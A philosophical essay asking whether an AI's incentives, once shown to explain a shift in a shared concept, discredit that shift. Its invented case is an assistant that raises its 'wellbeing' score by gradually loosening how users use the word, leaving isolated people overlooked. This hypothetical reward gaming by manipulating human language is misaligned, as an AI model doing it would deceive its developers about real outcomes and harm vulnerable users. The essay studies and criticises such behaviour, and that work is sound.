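# When an AI's incentives explain a change in our concepts: does the origin discredit the change?

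## The argument and the example used to test it

A debunking argument discredits a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. For example, a woman might realize that she thinks black cats are unlucky only because an uncle told her so when she was five. She will probably trust the belief a little less, even though she has learned nothing new about cats. Philosophers call an explanation of a belief's origin a genealogical explanation, and they have used such explanations against religious, moral and metaphysical beliefs.

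People can also make this kind of argument against a concept such as "disease", "consent" or "wellbeing", which is a shared way of sorting things. AI gives this version a new application, because AI systems now take part in much conversation and writing and so can affect what people mean by their words. Some changes of meaning would help a system score better on the objective its developers gave it. If people discovered that one of their concepts had changed for that reason, would the discovery discredit the change?

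### The wellbeing example

In an invented case, a company trains a conversational assistant to raise its users' wellbeing. The developers could not agree on a definition, so "wellbeing" in the assistant's objective means whatever the users' community means by it. Every month a panel of ordinary community members reads descriptions of users' lives and picks out the people who are doing well. The assistant's score is the number of people they pick.

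At first, people in this community say that someone is doing well if she has company, bearable work, decent health and something to look forward to. Over some years and many millions of conversations, a different usage spreads. When a user says that he works nights and has not seen a friend since spring, but that he can't complain, the assistant replies that he seems to be doing well. Other users get similar replies and begin to talk the same way among themselves. Eventually the community describes anyone who reports no complaint as doing well, and so does the panel.

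Suppose that 700 of 1,000 users report no complaint. Under the old usage, 500 of those 700 count as doing well. The other 200 are isolated, ill or overworked but have stopped mentioning it, and none of the 300 who complain are doing well either. The new usage counts all 700, so the score rises from 500 to 700 without any change in the users' lives. It also becomes easier to raise the score further, because a lonely man now counts as doing well once he stops mentioning his loneliness, whereas before the assistant had to find him company.

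The new usage has some merit. It lets people judge their own lives, and it is somewhat presumptuous for an outsider to tell a contented person that her life is going badly. The objection is that people adapt to bad conditions. Someone who has lived alone for ten years may stop minding, or may still mind but see no point in saying so. Both considerations appear in *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as adults who can determine what is good for them, and also to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

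The argument from respect falls slightly short of justifying the new usage, since a person who reports no complaint may never have judged her life as a whole. But a reasonable person could still defend the new usage, and the example depends on that. If the new concept were plainly worse, we could reject it without looking into its history.

### Changing a concept and changing an opinion

A concept is a way of sorting things, together with the conclusions people draw from the sorting. People who share the concept of wellbeing roughly agree about whom the word fits and what follows when it fits, for instance that the person needs no help. The concept changes when people apply the word to different cases or draw different conclusions from it. *Debunking Concepts* (Queloz, 2023) describes concepts as the building blocks of beliefs. Taken alone, they are neither true nor false.

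The night worker's neighbour might think he is doing badly, then change her mind when she finds out that he plays cards with his colleagues every morning after the shift. Her opinion would change because she had learned a fact about him, and "doing well" would still mean what it always did. In the wellbeing example, she already knew last year that he worked nights, saw nobody and never complained, and she said he was doing badly. This year she says he is doing well, though she has learned nothing new about him.

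Experiments have shown that AI can change opinions. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a theoretical paper on how AI-generated language feeds back into human language, cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Participants wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a debate, which shifted both the arguments they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. These shifts could have happened without any word changing its meaning.

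A change in opinion can be hard to distinguish from a change in concept. Someone might say that everybody in the wellbeing example has adopted a new opinion, that having no complaint is enough for doing well. People's reactions to the sentence "He never complains, but he isn't doing well" help show which change has happened. If they argue with it, they still treat the matter as one of opinion, but if they think the speaker has misused the words, the concept has changed. Liapis and Panagopoulos likewise count the correction of deviations as a sign that a pattern of machine origin has become a norm. Real communities would spend a long time between the two stages, but the example assumes that the change is complete.

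The difference matters because checking beliefs against the facts will not expose a bad concept. Once the usage has changed, "seven users in ten are doing well" is true, and a competent survey supports it. Any fault lies in the concept, and people have to examine the concept's merits to find it. Merits are whatever makes one concept better than a rival: how well it fits the world, whether its presuppositions are true, and how well it serves the needs of the people who use it.

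Evidence about AI and language mostly concerns shallower changes than this one. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that words AI models overuse have become more common in unscripted spoken English. It described direct influence from AI as plausible, but allowed that AI may only be speeding up a natural change. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and AI revisions of the same essays, using numerical representations of each text's meaning. Human revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while AI revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction. These findings concern word choice and the content of particular essays. A community can change much of its vocabulary without changing its concepts, and Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that evidence is harder to obtain for changes in distinctions and inferences than for changes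 in word choice.

### Deferential goal terms

In the assistant's objective, "wellbeing" is a deferential goal term, which is a word in an AI's goal that means whatever a human community means by it. Developers have decent reasons to write goals this way. Any definition they fix in advance will probably contain mistakes, and a term that follows the community's usage can improve as that usage improves.

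Anthropic comes close to the practice. When it uses an ethical term without further explanation, it generally means the term to "signify whatever it normally does when used in that context". But Anthropic also hopes that Claude will be good by the standard of a true, universal ethics, if there is one, and that standard would not change when usage changed. The constitution also describes a character, whereas the invented assistant has a number to maximise.

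A deferential term is vulnerable because the AI takes part in the conversations that fix the term's meaning. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued in the 1970s that what a word means depends partly on how a community uses it. Liapis and Panagopoulos reason that, if this is right, a technology that takes part in that use can change the meaning. The assistant can therefore get a higher score either by improving people's lives until more of them meet the standard or by loosening the standard.

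This gives the assistant an influence incentive, because changing people's usage is a means to scoring better. The assistant need not want or plan to do this. Under the informal definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training, even if the system doesn't act on that incentive. Replies that stretch the word "well" a little might earn slightly better scores than replies that don't, so that training makes them more frequent.

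An early version of this worry appears in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), which imagines an AI that takes its real goal to be its programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and so proposes to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. The programmer objects that what matters is the things he is satisfied with, not his satisfaction. Shifting how people use a word is a much milder intervention than brain surgery, and much easier to miss.

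Some forms of deference create no such incentive. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, separate semantic deference, where deferring is part of what a word means, from metasemantic deference, where deferring only settles which meaning the word gets. They have in mind people who take over a word from an AI, but the distinction can also be applied to an AI that takes over a word from people. If "wellbeing" in the objective means "whatever the community calls wellbeing", the target changes whenever usage changes, as the assistant's target does in the example. If the developers instead consulted the community's usage once and fixed a meaning, later shifts in usage don't change the target, and the assistant gains nothing by causing them.

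### The argument in numbered form

Applied to the example, the debunking argument runs as follows.

1. The usage of "wellbeing" changed because the change served the assistant's goals.
2. That a concept serves those goals is no sign that it is better than the concept it replaced.
3. If a change in a concept came about insensitively to the concept's merits, people should withdraw their confidence in it unless they find independent support.

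So people should withdraw their confidence in the new concept of wellbeing unless they find independent support for it.

The word "because" in premise 1 means that the benefit to the assistant's goals must help explain why the change took place. Many changes in language will happen to suit some AI system, and that alone doesn't satisfy the premise. Showing that the benefit helps explain the change is a substantial task, which involves a comparison with how people would have used the word had the assistant not influenced them.

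Premise 2 is easiest to see from the score. Under the new usage, 200 more people count as doing well, which adds 200 points whether the new usage is a moral advance or a disaster.

A cause is insensitive, in the sense of premise 3, if it would have produced the concept whether or not the concept was any good. Premises 1 and 2 make it likely, but not certain, that the incentive is such a cause. Users may have adopted the assistant's usage only because they thought the idea over and found it sound, and they may have rejected a worse one. In that case the incentive explains why the assistant proposed the usage, but the users' judgement explains why they adopted it. Whether the incentive is insensitive then depends largely on whether users judged the idea freely or relied on a selection of arguments that the assistant supplied.

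Independent support means reasons for the concept that people found and weighed without relying on the suspect source or on the concept itself. A survey showing that people without complaints are nearly all "doing well" would not qualify, because it uses the new concept to support that same concept. The "unless" clause has a precedent in Richard Joyce's work on the evolution of morality. According to Queloz, Joyce held that people who learn that their moral concepts came from natural selection should stay agnostic about the beliefs that rely on those concepts until they find solid evidence for or against those beliefs. Joyce's advice is ultimately about beliefs, so extending it to confidence in a concept needs a separate defence.

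For most speakers, the new concept had very little support to lose beyond the fact that everyone talks that way. Shared usage is ordinarily some evidence in a concept's favor, because a usage that many people have adopted separately, each for their own purposes, has passed a sort of test. Liapis and Panagopoulos give a reason to discount that evidence here. People who draw on the same few AI models choose from the same stock of suggestions, so their choices push the language in the same direction. Agreement among a million speakers who got their usage from one assistant is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a million who adopted it separately.

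### Why the argument does not commit the genetic fallacy

Philosophers' standard complaint against arguments from origins is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from the way it arose. Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, illustrates it with Xenophanes, the early Greek philosopher who remarked that if cattle and lions could paint, they would paint gods that looked like themselves. His remark suggests that the Greeks gave their gods human form only because they were human. Even if that is so, the gods might really look like people. There are exceptions, but only exotic ones, such as a belief that came from an all-knowing being who never lies, which would have to be true.

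Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. At about the same time, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which covers how someone arrived at a theory, from the context of justification, which covers whether there is good reason to accept it. He was writing in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin".

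That history is a fair warning for the present case, because "a machine started it" could easily become a slur of the same type, a way to dismiss an idea without examining it. The numbered argument requires more than an AI origin to discredit a concept. It would not discredit a concept that an AI had introduced and people had then tested for themselves, and it allows that some origins count in a concept's favour. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts about AI and human values, similarly holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor block legitimate ones.

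The argument concludes that the spread of the new usage of "wellbeing" is poor evidence of its merits. Even if the argument is sound, the new usage could still be the better one. Similarly, a court that learns someone paid a witness to say the light was red has lost a reason to believe the witness, but it may still believe the light was red if a camera recorded it. In Reichenbach's terms, the assistant's score belongs to discovery, while respect for people's own verdicts and the danger of adaptation belong to justification. The argument relies on a fact about discovery, and its "unless" clause then directs people to the reasons that belong to justification.

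The argument avoids the fallacy but may still be unsound, because its more modest conclusion can also be challenged. Srinivasan accepts that a belief's origins seem to threaten its justification when the process that produced it is indifferent to truth. But she doubts that anyone has found a good way to argue from that indifference to the conclusion that people do not know what they thought they knew.

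## How an origin can discredit a belief

Philosophers have developed debunking arguments mostly against beliefs, which are easier to debunk than concepts. A belief is true or false, so one can ask whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives these arguments a common form. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes something. The epistemic premise is that the process is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified.

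Suppose someone believes that her neighbour is honest only because of a coin flip. The flip has no connection with the neighbour's honesty, so once she realizes that it was her only basis for the belief, she can't reasonably keep the belief. Kahane calls such a realization an undermining defeater. It removes her reason for the belief without giving her any reason to think the neighbour dishonest.

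Kahane relies on an intuitive understanding of what "off track" means. Much of the dispute about debunking concerns that notion and what follows from it, so it helps to split his epistemic premise in two:

1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
2. Insensitivity premise: the process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. Linking principle: a person who learns this about her belief loses her justification for it, unless she has independent support.

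The causal premise requires the off-track process to explain the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth helps explain it. Finding a cause irrelevant to the belief's truth is not enough, because nearly every belief has one. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. This does not discredit his belief in the theory.

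Kahane also discusses a medical speculation that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease had some influence, it may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he already had reason to believe. Or it may have given him the belief, and he then looked for good reasons and kept believing because of them. Kahane distinguishes this second case from rationalization, where the same off-track influence also shapes the search for reasons.

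Debunking does the most damage to beliefs that no argument supports. We can examine Marx's arguments whatever his skin was like, but many beliefs about what is good or bad in itself rest on intuition alone. If a debunker discredits the intuition, the belief may have nothing left to support it. However, the opposite belief may have an equally bad origin.

### Street and Joyce on the evolution of morality

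The best-known recent debunking arguments concern morality. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good or what we have reason to do are independent of all our attitudes. She begins with how values affect survival. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants.

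On Street's account, natural selection shaped human moral judgements indirectly, by shaping more basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its young calls for a response. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that the circumstances called for killing another male's children, and our considered moral views would probably have been different too.

A realist then has to explain how natural selection relates to the independent truth about value. If the two are unrelated, Street says, our situation is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by chance.

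Street grants that people's reflection since then has changed our values a lot, and one might object that reflection can correct mistaken values. But people can only assess some of their values by relying on others. If the values they started with were mostly wrong, they have been using mistaken values to correct other mistaken values.

The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. People who felt they had reason to return favours did well because they returned favours, which would have helped them whether or not the feeling was correct. Her explanation needs no independent moral truths, and she thinks it is clearer and tells us more about why people make these judgements rather than others.

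Street gives up realism rather than telling people to give up their moral beliefs. If the truth about value depends on our attitudes, the forces that shaped our attitudes need not have led us away from it. Richard Joyce, whose advice to stay agnostic came up in the wellbeing example, draws a more sceptical conclusion.

Joyce also reaches it differently. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan (2015) associates him with the argument that we can explain our moral beliefs by evolution without mentioning their truth. That argument fails if moral facts are natural facts. For example, if being good is the same thing as promoting human welfare, goodness can have effects, and our beliefs about it may be among them. Joyce therefore has to argue separately that moral facts are not natural facts of this kind.

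### Sensitivity, safety and independence

Both arguments need a linking principle, and philosophers disagree about which one to use. The main candidates can be compared using a case Kahane mentions, a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable. Suppose her son finds a wallet and hands it in, and she believes he acted admirably. If he had kept the money, she would have believed that was admirable too.

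A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. The mother's belief is insensitive, since she would have admired her son either way. A belief is safe if she could not easily have formed a false one by a similar enough method. If the boy is ordinary and nearly kept the wallet, her belief is also unsafe, because her method is to approve of whatever he does and he might easily have behaved badly. A third test is whether she has independent reason to think she judges her son reliably. If she has only her fondness for him to rely on, she fails this test too.

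The tests can give different results when the details change. If the boy is so scrupulous that he would hardly ever do anything shabby, her belief is still insensitive, because she would have approved even if he had somehow kept the money. But it is now safe, because approving of everything he does will rarely lead her into error. Whether she passes the independence test depends on what else she knows. She passes if a teacher who doesn't much like the boy has told her how honest he is, but she fails if nobody has told her anything, even though her belief is safe.

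The reverse can also happen. Suppose the boy is ordinary again, and the mother's friends tell her, out of kindness, that she is if anything too hard on him. She now has independent reason to think herself reliable, at least until she learns that they were being kind, but her belief is neither sensitive nor safe.

Sensitivity is probably closest to what people have in mind when they say "you'd think that anyway". But as a condition on knowledge, it rules out far too much. Srinivasan uses the familiar example of a brain in a vat, which has no body and receives artificial experiences that seem real. If you were such a brain, you would still believe that you weren't, so your belief that you aren't one is insensitive. If knowledge requires sensitivity, you don't know that you aren't a brain in a vat. But having hands rules out being one, so it seems to follow that you don't know you have hands.

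Safety avoids this result because, as long as nobody is actually putting brains in vats, you could not easily have been wrong about having a body.

Both tests need adjusting for beliefs that could not have been false, which may well include basic moral principles. Srinivasan imagines someone bad at arithmetic who correctly guesses that 236 plus 582 is 818. This belief is true in every possible situation, so it counts as safe on the ordinary definition. She therefore suggests asking whether the person could easily have come to believe the opposite by a similar method. A guesser easily could, so the belief is unsafe on the adjusted test.

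The independence test has a strict version and a more lenient one. On the strict version, you may keep a belief only if you have independent reason to think you are reliable about such things. This standard is too demanding when applied to a whole subject at once. If people have to set aside all their moral beliefs before they check whether those beliefs are reliable, they have nothing left to check them with. The same problem would arise for beliefs based on the senses.

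Vavova (2016) asks in *Irrelevant Influences* whether everyday accusations such as "you just believe that because you are a liberal" should bother us as thinkers. Under her Good Independent Reason Principle, you must revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. Lacking proof of your own reliability doesn't by itself require you to revise it.

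The difference matters for evolution. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova describes the debunker as arguing that we have no reason to think evolutionary forces would track truths independent of our attitudes. The debunker's point is that we lack a reason for trust, so it fits the strict version better than the lenient one. The mother is in a worse position, because what we know about how doting parents tend to judge their children gives her a positive reason to doubt herself. The teacher's report might outweigh that reason.

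### Srinivasan's two objections

Srinivasan thinks that safety offers the debunker the most promising argument, and she directs her main objections at it. She uses her own feminism as an example. A critic tells her that she holds her feminist beliefs only because of a left-wing education, and that with a different education she would have held others. He says that her method is to believe what her political upbringing taught her, and that this method could easily have led her to false beliefs.

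She replies that she used a different method, which was to reflect on the experiences of women, including her own, with the help of feminist theory. People with patriarchal beliefs, she says, used a worse one, which was to go along with a false ideology. The critic will object that she can call her method better only by assuming that feminism is true. But he makes a similar assumption, since he treats her reflection and someone else's indoctrination as a single method because he already thinks that her beliefs are not knowledge.

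Epistemologists use the term "generality problem" for the fact that the method behind any belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and whether the belief counts as reliable depends on the description. Hardly any belief counts as reliable if the description is very broad ("believing what one grew up with"), while every true belief does if the description is narrow enough to fit only one occasion. The right description must be somewhere in between, but according to Srinivasan we can't find it without taking a view on which of the disputed beliefs are knowledge.

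The critic could insist that she confirm her method without using the beliefs it produced. Srinivasan doubts that this is always a fair demand. Suppose you learn that a friend, whose judgement you trust as much as your own, thinks homosexuality is immoral, and no argument changes his mind. You should probably conclude that his judgement, not yours, is impaired on this subject. Yet your only ground for concluding this is that homosexuality is not immoral, which he denies.

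This example is strong, but it shows less than it might appear to. The friend's disagreement gives you no particular information about how you came to hold your own view. If you also learned that somebody had paid your teachers to instil that view, the same reply would sound much weaker.

Srinivasan's other objection is that the debunker's argument undermines itself. He holds that beliefs with a contingent origin in culture or evolution are unjustified, but his own belief in the safety principle has such an origin. She points out that a person is much more likely to accept that principle after studying philosophy at Oxford in recent years. If contingent origins discredit moral beliefs, they should also discredit this belief about knowledge, and then he can give no one a good reason to accept his conclusion.

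Some debunkers answer that their principles come from good scientific practice, not philosophical intuition. Srinivasan finds this optimistic. Science may support the general idea that reliability matters, but no scientist has tested the claim that evidence of unreliability always obliges a person to abandon a belief. Several respectable positions in epistemology deny this claim. Some philosophers hold that a person who knows something may dismiss misleading evidence against her reliability. Others think that a person can rationally keep a belief while believing that it is unjustified.

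Roger White has related doubts about debunking in general. Srinivasan cites his 2010 paper "You Just Believe That Because..." on how hard it is to find a principle that casts doubt on the intended beliefs but not on ordinary knowledge. My belief that Paris is the capital of France depends on my having gone to a school that taught it, and nobody considers this a reason to doubt it. A debunker has to explain why an upbringing that teaches moral views is different, and each explanation Srinivasan considers rests on a disputed claim about knowledge.

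Appealing to probability doesn't avoid the difficulty. Srinivasan imagines that Mary, who tells the truth half the time, reports that Liz is in Hawaii. Given only Mary's record, the report has an even chance of being true. But if you have just seen Liz in Oxford, you can ignore the even chance. Similarly, the origin of a belief is seldom the only evidence a person has about it. A debunker who insists on considering only the origin is close to the sceptic who won't let you cite your hands as evidence of an external world.

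Srinivasan acknowledges that none of this shows the debunker's conclusion is false. The debunker may be pointing out a conflict within standards that we accept too, in which case the problem is as much ours as the debunker's.

### Genealogical luck

According to Srinivasan, even a failed debunking argument puts some pressure on the believer. If my moral beliefs are knowledge and those of someone raised differently are not, then my upbringing must have enabled me to see something that hers prevented her from seeing. I have to regard myself as lucky in my upbringing, which Srinivasan calls genealogical luck.

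It is often reasonable to believe that we are lucky to live when we do. William Paley, the theologian who argued that living things show the work of a designer, died before Darwin was born. We can say without embarrassment that we are lucky to live after Darwin, because Paley would presumably have changed his mind if he had seen the evidence.

Moral disagreements are less comfortable. A sincere Catholic theologian may know every fact and argument that Srinivasan knows and still think homosexuality wrong. Srinivasan can only reason that homosexuality is permissible, that she believes it is, and that she must therefore be the lucky one. She thinks a person can be justified in reasoning this way, but it doesn't help someone who has already lost confidence in the belief, because they can no longer use it as a premise.

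Claims to luck of this kind also have an ugly history, since powerful groups have used them to justify ruling over others. Srinivasan does not therefore reject all such claims. She is much more sympathetic when black women say their position lets them see something about society that others miss.

### When the cause is an agent with a known goal

The assistant in the wellbeing example has a definite objective, which its developers wrote down. Evolution, by contrast, has no goals, and an upbringing mixes so many influences that nobody can say precisely what it was meant to achieve. Does this difference strengthen the debunker's position?

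There is reason to think that a belief's origin can discredit it. Ratcliffe (2025), in *Out of the Fly-Bottle*, counts White, Srinivasan and Vavova among those who doubt that a belief's history bears on its rational standing, but holds that in a number of cases it plainly does. The doting mother seems to be one of these cases. The assistant may be another, since its objective partly indicates what it would have promoted.

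The relevant belief is that a person who reports no complaint is doing well. A critic could show that the assistant would have promoted this belief regardless of its truth without first deciding what wellbeing is. The company could train a second copy whose score falls whenever the panel picks someone. If that copy taught people to call fewer and fewer lives good, in replies that sounded just as reasonable, the critic would have strong evidence that the scoring determined which way the concept changed. Evolutionary explanations of belief can't be tested this way, because nobody can run evolution again with a different target.

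This makes the case resemble one on which most epistemologists agree. Srinivasan describes a pupil, Charlotte, who sees a red book on a laboratory table. A teacher she has every reason to trust then tells her that a red light is shining on the table, which makes other colours look red. Unless Charlotte has other evidence about the book, most epistemologists would say she is no longer justified in believing it is red. Srinivasan doubts that facts about culture or evolution amount to a warning of that kind. The results of the second training run would come much closer to one, although a philosopher who denies that such warnings ever remove justification would also deny that these results do.

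The safety test works less well here than it does for evolution. If the belief is true at all, it is probably one that could not have been false, so we have to ask whether people could easily have formed the opposite belief by a similar method. They could not, because the assistant's score would have pushed them the same way every time. A steady bias can therefore pass the test even though a random influence would fail it. The critic can describe the method more broadly, as adopting whatever usage suits an AI's score, and point out that it would lead to errors with other words. But choosing that description raises the generality problem again.

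Vavova's principle seems to me a better fit. It requires a positive reason to think the community is mistaken, and the assistant's incentive can supply one if most of the usages that would raise the score are bad. Many obviously are. For example, the assistant would gain just as much if people said that anyone who had stopped answering messages was doing well. Someone who knew only that a usage had spread because it raised the score should not expect it to be good. If she knows more, she has to weigh that against the origin, as the mother does with the teacher's report.

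The charge of self-defeat is also weaker here. A critic of the assistant need not claim that all contingent origins discredit beliefs, only that people should discount a source when they have good evidence that it would have promoted the same view whether or not the view was true. This narrower claim has a contingent origin too, but by its own standard that is no objection without evidence that something promoted the claim regardless of its truth. Such evidence might turn up if the assistant had also changed what people mean by "evidence" or "bias", and that would be a serious problem for the critic. Epistemologists also dispute the narrower claim, so Srinivasan's objection keeps some force.

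Street's solution is less attractive in this case than in hers. She protects moral beliefs by making moral truth depend on our attitudes. If the truth about wellbeing depended only on current attitudes, the assistant could make the new belief true by spreading it. A view like Street's is more demanding, because it appeals to all of a person's values after reflection. But an assistant that influenced enough of those values could still affect the standard people use to judge its influence.

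Anyone who keeps the new belief because it has spread must assume that the usage that added 200 points to the assistant's score also happened to be the right one. The new usage could be right, but people who remember the old one cannot use the new belief to show that it is.

She has a better reply, which is the one Srinivasan gave about feminism. She can deny that she just went along with the assistant. She can say that it raised the idea, and that she decided the idea was right after thinking about how presumptuous it is to overrule a contented person. The generality problem then returns, because the critic will describe her method as following the assistant and she will describe it as thinking for herself. It would be useful to know how many people reach her view after hearing the case for and against it from someone other than the assistant.

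## How an origin can discredit a concept

The tests for beliefs don't transfer directly to concepts, because they all depend on a belief being true or false, and a concept is neither. If a critic says that the assistant would have spread the new concept of wellbeing "whether or not it was true", her claim has no definite meaning. She has to find something other than truth that the assistant's incentive was insensitive to.

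To debunk something is to show that it is empty, which need not mean showing that it is false. Queloz traces the word to 1820, when the congressman Felix Walker gave a long and mostly irrelevant speech "for Buncombe", the place he represented, and "bunkum" came to mean empty talk. Queloz thinks the history of a concept can debunk it in three ways. Epistemological debunking attacks a claim that people accept in using the concept. Metaphysical debunking shows that the concept doesn't match how the world is divided up. Ethical debunking shows that the concept doesn't help its users to live, or that it helps someone else at their expense.

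### Claims that come with a concept

Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off. Anyone who said that a log had lost its phlogiston assumed that phlogiston existed. It doesn't, so nearly everything people believed about it was mistaken, apart from beliefs that don't assume it exists, such as "chemists used to believe in phlogiston".

Richard Joyce's argument about morality works in a similar way. He imagines a pill that gives people the concept of Napoleon and a tendency to form beliefs about him. Suppose you discover that you have the concept only because someone slipped you the pill. You have lost your reason for thinking Napoleon existed, though you haven't learned that he didn't. Your beliefs about his battles all require that he existed, so the discovery casts doubt on them too, whereas a pill that gave you only the belief that he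 lost at Waterloo would discredit only that belief. Joyce thinks natural selection acted like the first pill, since without it we would have no concepts such as obligation or desert.

Queloz points out that the pill discredits the concept only because it discredits the belief that there was such a man. A concept can be bad without any mistake about what exists, since many slurs apply to real people. And a concept that nothing in the world satisfies isn't always faulty. Scientists knowingly use idealizations of this kind, which are no less useful for it.

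The philosopher Matti Eklund has a broader account, on which a concept is objectionable if using it presupposes a false claim about how things ought to be. His example is "slutty". Some behaviour fits the word, but whoever uses it presumably takes for granted that the behaviour is shameful. The history of such a word can help people notice the presupposition, because it shows who shaped the word and in whose interest.

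In the wellbeing example, the new concept applies to 700 people who report no complaint. It therefore isn't empty, and the Napoleon pill is a poor model for it. Eklund's account fits better. The test for doing well changed, but people still concluded that anyone who passed it needed no help. That conclusion was reasonable under the old usage, since someone with company, bearable work, decent health and something to look forward to probably doesn't need much help. With the new test, people must presuppose that someone who reports no complaint needs no help. If they had dropped the conclusion along with the old test, "doing well" would have become a harmless label for people who don't complain.

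Whether the presupposition is false depends partly on how many of the 200 people who stopped mentioning their troubles still mind them, which a patient interviewer could find out. It also depends on the moral question of whether a lonely man who really doesn't mind being alone needs anything from anybody. The assistant's incentive doesn't answer either question. It only removes one reason for accepting the presupposition, which was that everybody else seemed to accept it.

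So the epistemological mode has some success against the new concept, but only by turning the case back into an argument about a belief.

### Fit with the world

Srinivasan suggests that a genealogy can also threaten a concept's aptness, meaning its ability to "carve the world 'at its joints'". The standard example of a concept that lacks this ability is Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing examined before a certain date is grue if it is green, and a thing examined later is grue if it is blue. "This emerald is grue" can be true, and people can have good evidence for it, but nothing about how colours behave changes on that date. According to the metaphysician Theodore Sider, a community could have only true and justified beliefs and still have the wrong concepts.

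A concept's origin can give us reason to suspect this fault. Queloz imagines children who pick up some of their concepts in virtual reality, where objects behave differently from physical ones. If they learn that a concept came from virtual reality, they have reason to distrust it as a guide to physical objects.

The assistant's score was just as unconnected to any natural divisions in the world, so there is no reason to expect the new concept of wellbeing to match them. It might still match them, since it has a single simple test, while the old concept combined four rather different things. But the new concept groups a man who has stopped minding his loneliness with one who minds but doesn't say so, and the two will probably behave differently when someone invites them to supper.

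This is a defect if people want the concept for predicting behaviour, but mostly they don't. Queloz doubts that concepts of this kind serve to map the world. People use them to decide what to do and to coordinate with each other. Even Sider thinks only concepts like those of fundamental physics have much chance of carving at the joints, and that the choice between two other concepts equally far from the joints is insubstantial. The metaphysical mode therefore gives critics of the new usage very little support.

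### Whose needs a concept serves

The ethical mode starts from what a concept does for the people who use it. Queloz's *Tracing Concepts to Needs* introduces this idea through a disagreement about probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that probabilities are objective relations between statements, and that we can perceive them. On his view, we can just see that we are more likely to get home alive walking under a clear sky than in a thunderstorm. His friend Frank Ramsey asked what relation leads from "Napoleon was a great general" to "My carpet is blue". Ramsey said he perceived no such relations and suspected that nobody else did either.

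Ramsey looked instead at what people do with the concept of probability. A walker who is fairly sure that this is the path back to the campsite has to decide whether to stop and check the map. It helps if she can say how sure she is and compare that with how sure her companions are. People need something like the concept of probability because, unlike an all-knowing being, they must act on beliefs they only partly hold.

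Queloz calls the combination of conditions that makes a concept useful its "need matrix". It consists of people's concerns (what they care about), their limited capacities, and their circumstances. The walker wants to get back, can't be certain of the way, and is in a place where paths are easy to confuse. If any one of these conditions changes enough, the need disappears. Likewise, the concept of causation is useful to us because we care about changing things, can intervene, and live in a world where interventions have regular results. Intelligent trees that could watch the world but never act on it would have no use for the concept.

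Once a critic has found the need matrix behind a concept, she can ask whether we share it. The concept of honour may have arisen among people who had no police and whose wealth was in cattle, which are easy to steal. A man known to avenge even a small theft, and to give up more than the animal was worth to do so, would have fewer animals stolen. Where courts and police protect property, that reason for thinking in terms of honour no longer applies, though there may be others.

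People can also share a need but have a concept that serves it badly. Queloz cites the historian Quentin Skinner, whose work suggests that we need a concept of liberty, but that the modern conception, freedom from interference, serves us less well than an older one, freedom from domination.

The most damaging discovery about a concept is that it serves a concern we oppose. Queloz describes a young woman who comes to suspect that the concept of chastity now mainly meets the needs of men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. She gradually stops living by it. She need not think that any statement about who is chaste is false or unjustified, and she can even grant that people who still use the concept have knowledge, though she no longer wants that knowledge herself. Queloz therefore rejects Joyce's principle that undermining a concept undermines every belief in which it figures.

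The people in the example care about one another, at least a little, but they have limited time and can't see much of each other's lives. They live with loneliness, illness and overwork, which other people can often relieve, so they need a way to tell who could do with attention and who can manage without it. The old concept of wellbeing met this need better than the new one, which leads people to overlook anyone who has gone quiet.

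The new concept suits a different need matrix, in which a higher count from the panel replaces the concern for one another, and changing how people talk is easier than finding a night worker a friend. A looser standard is very useful to the assistant under those conditions, but the users don't share them.

Queloz defines needs by what someone cares about, and the assistant may not care about anything. If it doesn't, the new concept meets no need of the assistant's, though it may meet one of the company's if a high score is good for business. This weakens the comparison with chastity, where one group gains at the expense of another. The developers also wanted the users to live well, a concern the users presumably share. Still, the users can find that they have little need for the new concept without identifying anyone who profits from it.

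Some of them do need it. A contented woman who is tired of hearing what her life lacks would welcome a word that ends the discussion. But she already had the word "content". When people used both words in their old senses, a friend could say that she was content but not doing well, and she could answer that being content was enough for her. The new usage spares her that conversation, but it also means that nobody asks about the lonely man any more.

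Queloz accepts that a genealogy can debunk a concept for one person and vindicate it for another, because their needs differ. The ethical mode is the most successful of the three against the new concept, but its success also depends on people's needs. It gives the isolated users, and anyone who wants to help them, a strong reason to stop thinking in the new terms, but gives the contented woman a much weaker one.

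### Effects that explain why a concept lasts

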